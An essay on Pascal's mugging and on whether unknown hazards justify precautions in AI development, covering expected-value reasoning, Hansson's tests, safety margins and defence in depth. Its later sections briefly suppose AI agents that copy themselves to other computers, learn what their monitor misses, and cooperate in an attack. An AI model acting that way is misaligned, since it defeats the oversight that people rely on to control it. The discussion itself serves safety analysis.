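A big enough L brings the bar C/L as close to zero as anyone likes. In a Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to oblige someone to accept an absurd demand. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill simulated people if refused. The number of people is far larger than 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes.

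The stranger can name such a number in a few symbols. On one formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely, each extra bit in the shortest description of a hypothesis halves its probability. But a slightly longer description can name a vastly larger number of victims, so the stakes rise much faster than the probability falls, and someone who decides by multiplying the two should hand over the money.

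Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. The mugger offers to return double the contents of Pascal's wallet the next day, then ten times, then 2,000 times. Pascal sensibly refuses, because the bigger the promise, the less likely the mugger is to keep it. The mugger then claims magic powers, reminds Pascal that "we are all fallible", and gets him to put the chance of a kept promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, however extravagant the promise. After Pascal has settled on that number, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The offer is worth 100 happy days on average and the money in the wallet is worth one, so Pascal pays.

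An unsupported residual probability can be exploited in the same way. Suppose a campaigner wants to ban a chess program because it might cause human extinction in some way nobody has thought of. The developer, not wanting to seem arrogant, concedes a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion. The campaigner then argues that extinction would prevent the births of perhaps 10³⁰ people, so the expected loss from the program is 100 trillion lives. This calculation uses no facts about the program, and the campaigner can offset any smaller probability by assuming a larger future population.

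In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to persuade Pascal to buy him a pint. He doesn't need magic powers, because his argument relies on the size of humanity's possible future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

Ord and colleagues also start from the thought that we might be wrong, but they can then check how often arguments fail and look for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The most serious weakness in their approach is estimating P(X|not A). Someone who picks a value for it without evidence and multiplies it by an enormous loss reasons much as the mugger does.

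### How small is too small?

Price replies that the Pascal's mugging objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. Lewis, in "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", adds that people routinely and sensibly guard against much smaller risks. Pilots train for engine failure even though an airliner's engine fails only about once in 400,000 flying hours, and the chance that an engine failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight. Lewis suggests that risks of one in a million or more should never prompt worries about Pascal's mugging, and leaves open whether far smaller risks should be treated differently.

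How small a risk looks also depends on how finely someone divides it. Lewis estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways carries about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did this once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance of being hurt. A person who ignored very small risks would see no reason to look at any single crossing, and would end up taking on that much larger lifetime risk.

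Lewis's examples show that a low probability is no reason to ignore a risk. But airlines know their failure rates from millions of flights, so the examples don't help someone who has no basis for estimating the probability.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that the size of the danger is the wrong thing to look at. Imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. What matters is the chance that an action averts the disaster. In symbols, the expected benefit of acting is

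[P(X if you don't act) − P(X if you act)] × L.

This is a good correction to Price's reply, because a 10% risk of catastrophe does not by itself mean that any particular person or policy can reduce it. Thornley still thinks an individual's chance of helping to prevent an AI catastrophe is high enough to matter, since most people are only a few introductions away from a political leader or the head of an AI company.

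Some people replied to Thornley that the question is usually what a government or society should do, and that a large actor can plausibly reduce a large risk. Others pointed out that small contributions add up. If 10,000 people together lower a risk by one percentage point, each lowers it by one in a million on average. If they all followed advice to ignore so small a chance, they would give up the whole percentage point.

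Comparisons with aviation don't address a different complaint that critics often have when they call AI safety a Pascal's mugging. They think its supporters talk a lot about the stakes but offer too little evidence that the danger is real or that their work reduces it.

Thornley's test is hardest to pass when nobody has identified the hazard. Suppose a company assigns a 3% probability to catastrophes that aren't on its list of AI hazards, and considers delaying a model by six months. The delay might give researchers time to discover a hazard. It might also let a less careful rival get ahead, or leave the world without a system that would have caught the problem. If the company thinks the delay is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit is zero, however much is at stake.

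If the company thinks the delay is 51% likely to help and 49% likely to harm, the expected reduction in risk is 2 in 100,000. That is twenty times Lewis's threshold and, with eight billion lives at stake, amounts to 160,000 expected lives saved. But the whole benefit comes from choosing 51% over 49%, and the company may have no evidence for that choice when nobody can describe the hazard.

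## Which precautions can unknown hazards justify?

Critics argue that if a company should stop work because of a possible unseen danger, with no evidence that a delay is more likely to help than to harm, then everything else should stop too. Crease makes this point against Reynosa, a poet and painter who feared the Large Hadron Collider. Somebody could invent a theory of insanity in which poetry and painting have some chance of driving people to mass murder, and by Reynosa's logic that would be enough to ban both. Crease adds that such arguments discourage research, even though investigating the world is far safer than not investigating it.

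Crease compares the appeal to shooting a suspect who shows no sign of ill intent and explaining, "You never know!" The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, uses the same words to defend a precaution. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to because, you never know, it might be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down. Both precautions are based on a bare possibility, but shooting the suspect may kill him, while putting down the pistol only deprives the visitor of a moment's fun.

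### The pencil objection

Ord and colleagues, whose formula gives weight to the chance that a safety argument is flawed, raise a similar objection to their own reasoning. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so their reasoning might seem to forbid even that. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so, and the expected losses balance out. They add that their method relies only on a weak form of decision theory, so it could go wrong only if decision theory itself were flawed. This second reply is less reassuring, because a sound method still gives bad answers when it is applied to a made-up probability.

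The first reply creates a problem for anyone who appeals to unknown unknowns. People who worried about colliders could name mechanisms, such as black holes that might swallow the Earth, or strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the planet into more strangelets. Nobody can describe the mechanism of an unknown unknown, so by the pencil reasoning the unknown dangers of each choice should balance out too, unless there is some other reason to think one choice more dangerous.

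Even for the collider, Ord and colleagues called only for further analysis. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million, because destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If the safety report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low.

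### Ignorance as a reason to go ahead

Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, uses ignorance to support the opposite policy. He argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He also thinks that people who argue about the far future talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together.

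Cowen expects readers to ask whether they would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because Americans' long period of safety and slow technological change is ending whatever they do about AI. He wants to "take the plunge" because AI at least offers them some benefits, including help with other existential risks and perhaps a longer period of American dominance.

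The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), he imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody knows what it will do, but that is not a good reason to relax. Killing everyone might be only one item on a list of a hundred things the aliens might want, along with trade, scientific study or converts to their religion. That would not make the chance of extinction 1%, because the items need not be equally likely or equally specific.

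Comparisons with the past don't settle the matter either. Alexander notes that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture. He also says that a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human ancestry, with the predecessor dying out every time. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second suggests a risk near 100%, so anyone who relies on one of them has to explain why it is the better comparison.

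Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has a similar problem. He says that someone who knows nothing about whether a statement is true should give it a probability of 50%. The rule therefore gives 50% each to "the aliens are hostile", "the aliens are friendly" and "the aliens don't care about us", and these probabilities add up to 150% when they should add up to 100%. Dividing the probability equally among the three gives each a third, but splitting hostility into conquest and extermination changes the numbers again. Alexander doesn't use the rule to reach his own estimate of a 33% chance of extinction from AI, so this problem doesn't undermine his objection to Cowen.

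He is a little unfair to Cowen, though, because Cowen's argument depends on the claim that the quiet period is ending anyway. But even if that claim is true, it doesn't determine how fast to develop AI. People who have to board some plane can still ask a mechanic to check the engines first. Cowen seems to accept this, since he supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, and has funded some of it. He also predicts that the good from AI will "considerably outweigh" the bad, though he says nobody can make long-range forecasts of that kind.

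### Two tests for a bare possibility

Hansson calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a conclusion from the bare possibility that an action has some consequence. Examples are "AI could wipe us out, so stop" and "AI could cure cancer, so hurry". Anyone can make an unlimited number of these arguments, because almost any action could, for example, set off a social conflict that ends in war. People then tend to consider only the possibilities already mentioned, or to pick the ones that suit them. Hansson, who was writing about nanotechnology, proposes two tests to correct this.

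The test of alternative effects is whether the action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ might be toxic after years of use. They might also cure diseases better than any existing treatment, so the bare possibility of toxicity does not justify stopping the research.

The test of alternative causes is whether a similar harm is just as plausible without the action. For example, some people objected to nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between those who have access to it and those who don't. But any useful technology could do the same, including whatever researchers would work on instead.

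The warning about the pistol passes both tests. Nothing comparably good could come of pulling the trigger, and the visitor is in no similar danger if he puts the pistol down.

The argument "training this model could cause a disaster nobody has imagined, so do not train it" fails both tests. It fails one because the model could also prevent a disaster nobody has imagined. Hansson requires only that nobody can tell which effect is more plausible, not proof that they are equally likely, and nobody can tell when both are impossible to describe. The argument fails the other test because an unimagined disaster could also happen if the company didn't train the model, perhaps because of a rival's model or something unrelated to AI.

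That doesn't mean the company should train the model. Hansson notes that when the opposite effects matter equally, the test only removes the argument against acting and doesn't give a reason to act. The argument "This model could bring benefits nobody has imagined, so train it" fails for the same reasons.

### Many gods and many catastrophes

The philosopher Neil Manson uses Pascal's wager to make a similar objection. As Hájek and Jackson present the wager in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, believing in God has infinite expected value if the reward for believing is infinite and there is any chance that God exists. An old reply is that there might be other gods, including one who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be safe.

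Manson criticizes what he calls the catastrophe principle, which recommends a precaution whenever an activity might conceivably cause a catastrophe. He objects that the precaution might conceivably cause a catastrophe too, as *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains. In one of Manson's examples, cuts to greenhouse gas emissions lead to a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist regimes and nuclear war.

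In an early workshop draft, *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) replies that this kind of deadlock arises when the losses are infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite, so cutting emissions and not cutting them come out equally bad. If the loss is enormous but finite, the more likely catastrophe counts for more. Scientists understand how high emissions could lead to disaster, whereas the route from emissions cuts to nuclear war is far-fetched.

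This is a good answer for climate change, but it doesn't help much with a hazard nobody can describe, because there is no mechanism to compare.

### When surprises are likely to be serious

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies*, adds criteria for judging how seriously to take a mere possibility. He asks whether the action is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems, questions that can be answered without identifying a specific hazard.

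In one training run, a company retrains its spam filter on last month's email. In another, it trains an agent more capable than any before it, which will write software for thousands of businesses and could copy itself to other computers.

Unlike the spam filter, the agent is new. Most physicists were relaxed about colliders partly because the collisions were not new. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have long caused the same kind of collisions, many at much higher energies.

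If the filter goes wrong, people lose some email until the company restores the old version, but a faulty agent may have copies that nobody can find. The agent's code would also end up in banks, hospitals and power grids, which depend on one another in ways that no one fully understands.

Novelty and wide reach make a surprise bigger, but they don't make it more likely to be bad. The printing press had both, and Cowen would choose to have it again. Interference with complex systems does give some reason to expect harm. For example, people have spent decades adjusting power grids until they work, so most unplanned changes to them will be for the worse. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas a company that delays training a model can usually train it later, although patients who needed a drug the model would have discovered may have died by then.

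These are reasons to be more careful with the agent than with the filter, but they don't show that the company should abandon the agent. In 1969 a letter in *Nature* warned scientists not to make polywater, a supposed new form of water, in case it spread to all the natural water on Earth and ended life. That warning meets Hansson's criteria very well. But polywater did not exist, and scientists might never have learned this if the warning had stopped their experiments. Working with small sealed samples would have been a better precaution.

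### Precautions that need no description of the hazard

Turner and Hartzell distinguish several things people call precautions: giving up a risky activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, and arranging in advance to repair it. They also ask how anyone could know which precaution is most effective without understanding what would cause the harm.

Some precautions can protect against unknown hazards because they work against many causes, as a sprinkler works however the fire started. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers can indulge in what-ifs about gods with strange motives, but that safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot. Engineers need protection that works even against hazards they haven't thought of, and two of their usual methods are safety margins and defence in depth.

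A safety margin is a deliberate gap between the limit at which people operate a system and the limit at which they expect it to fail. A lift cable that can hold ten times the permitted load can withstand overloading, wear and even a manufacturing fault that nobody has thought of, provided that the fault reduces the cable's strength. A margin protects only against hazards that affect the quantity it is measured in, so extra cable strength does not protect a passenger when the doors open between floors.

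The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, which Ord and colleagues use as an example of a faulty model, shows how a safety margin can guard against an unforeseen error and how it might still fail. In 1954 the designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died. A safety zone planned for twice the largest predicted explosion would have allowed for 16 megatons, without anyone having to foresee the role of lithium-7. But it might still have failed if the wind had carried the fallout in an unexpected direction.

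An AI developer could use a margin in the same way. Suppose it expects agents to become dangerous once they can do a month's work unsupervised, and restricts them when they can do a week's. The margin helps if agents become dangerous at two weeks for some unforeseen reason. It doesn't help if a thousand agents that can each do only a day's work start cooperating, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. The limit is also much less certain than the load at which a lift cable will snap, which engineers know roughly because they have snapped many cables.

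Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause disaster. A company might keep its agent on isolated computers, have a second AI monitor it, and require a person to approve important actions. If each safeguard fails 1 time in 10 and the failures are independent, all three will fail together only 1 time in 1,000.

In practice they may not be, as with the agent that works out what its monitor misses. A common-cause failure is a single flaw or event that defeats several safeguards at once. If there is a 2% chance of one, the probability that all three safeguards fail is

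0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. A fourth safeguard of the same quality would lower this only to about 2.0%. Halving the chance of a common-cause failure would bring it down to about 1.1%, so the company should spend its money on making the safeguards less alike.

It is hard to make safeguards independent of each other. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because of leftover code, and the backup guidance computer could not prevent the explosion because it ran the same software. Two AI monitors built from the same underlying model may likewise miss the same things.

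Safety arguments can have layers too. According to Ord and colleagues, the physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. They then argued that one that didn't evaporate would keep its electric charge. It would have to lose that charge to be dangerous when any black holes made by cosmic rays are not. Finally, they argued that even a stable, neutral black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a kind that would already have destroyed stars astronomers can still see. Each argument applies even if the one before it fails, but all three rely on present-day physics, so a deep enough mistake there could make them all fail.

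### How much should precautions cost?

Engineers can always widen a margin or add another safeguard, so these methods need a limit. The 1992 Rio Declaration calls only for "cost-effective measures" against serious environmental threats. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* contrasts this with a stronger rule from the risk researcher Terje Aven that requires taking precautions or not carrying out the activity, whatever the cost.

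Aven's rule would bring back the original objection, because the threat of a surprise never goes away. But it's hard to tell whether a measure is cost-effective when nobody knows how much it reduces an unknown risk.

One way round this is to start with the losses from known hazards that a precaution would prevent. Suppose that isolation, monitoring and backups cost a company $10 million a year, and that it expects them to prevent $8 million of losses from ordinary bugs, theft and hacking. Unknown hazards then have to justify only the remaining $2 million. They would have to justify the entire cost of a measure that addresses no known hazard, so such a measure should be cheap.

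In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. A government could justify such a policy without appealing to unknown hazards, which is a good reason to adopt it. The government would not first have to settle who bears the burden of proof.

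However, the advice is too strict as a condition for every policy. Fire insurance would fail that condition, because it isn't worth buying if the risk of fire is negligible. A reader of the essay replied that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

Suppose that compulsory safety tests would cost society $1 billion more than they save if the risk from AI is negligible, but bring a net benefit of $50 billion if it is high. The tests fail Narayanan and Kapoor's condition, but on average they are worth having if the chance that the risk is high exceeds about 2%. Suppose also that a ten-year halt to AI development would lose $500 billion if the risk is negligible and gain $1,000 billion if it is high. The halt would then need a chance of more than one in three. A government could therefore introduce the tests without deciding whether the chance is 5% or 50%, but it would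 have to settle that question before deciding on the halt.
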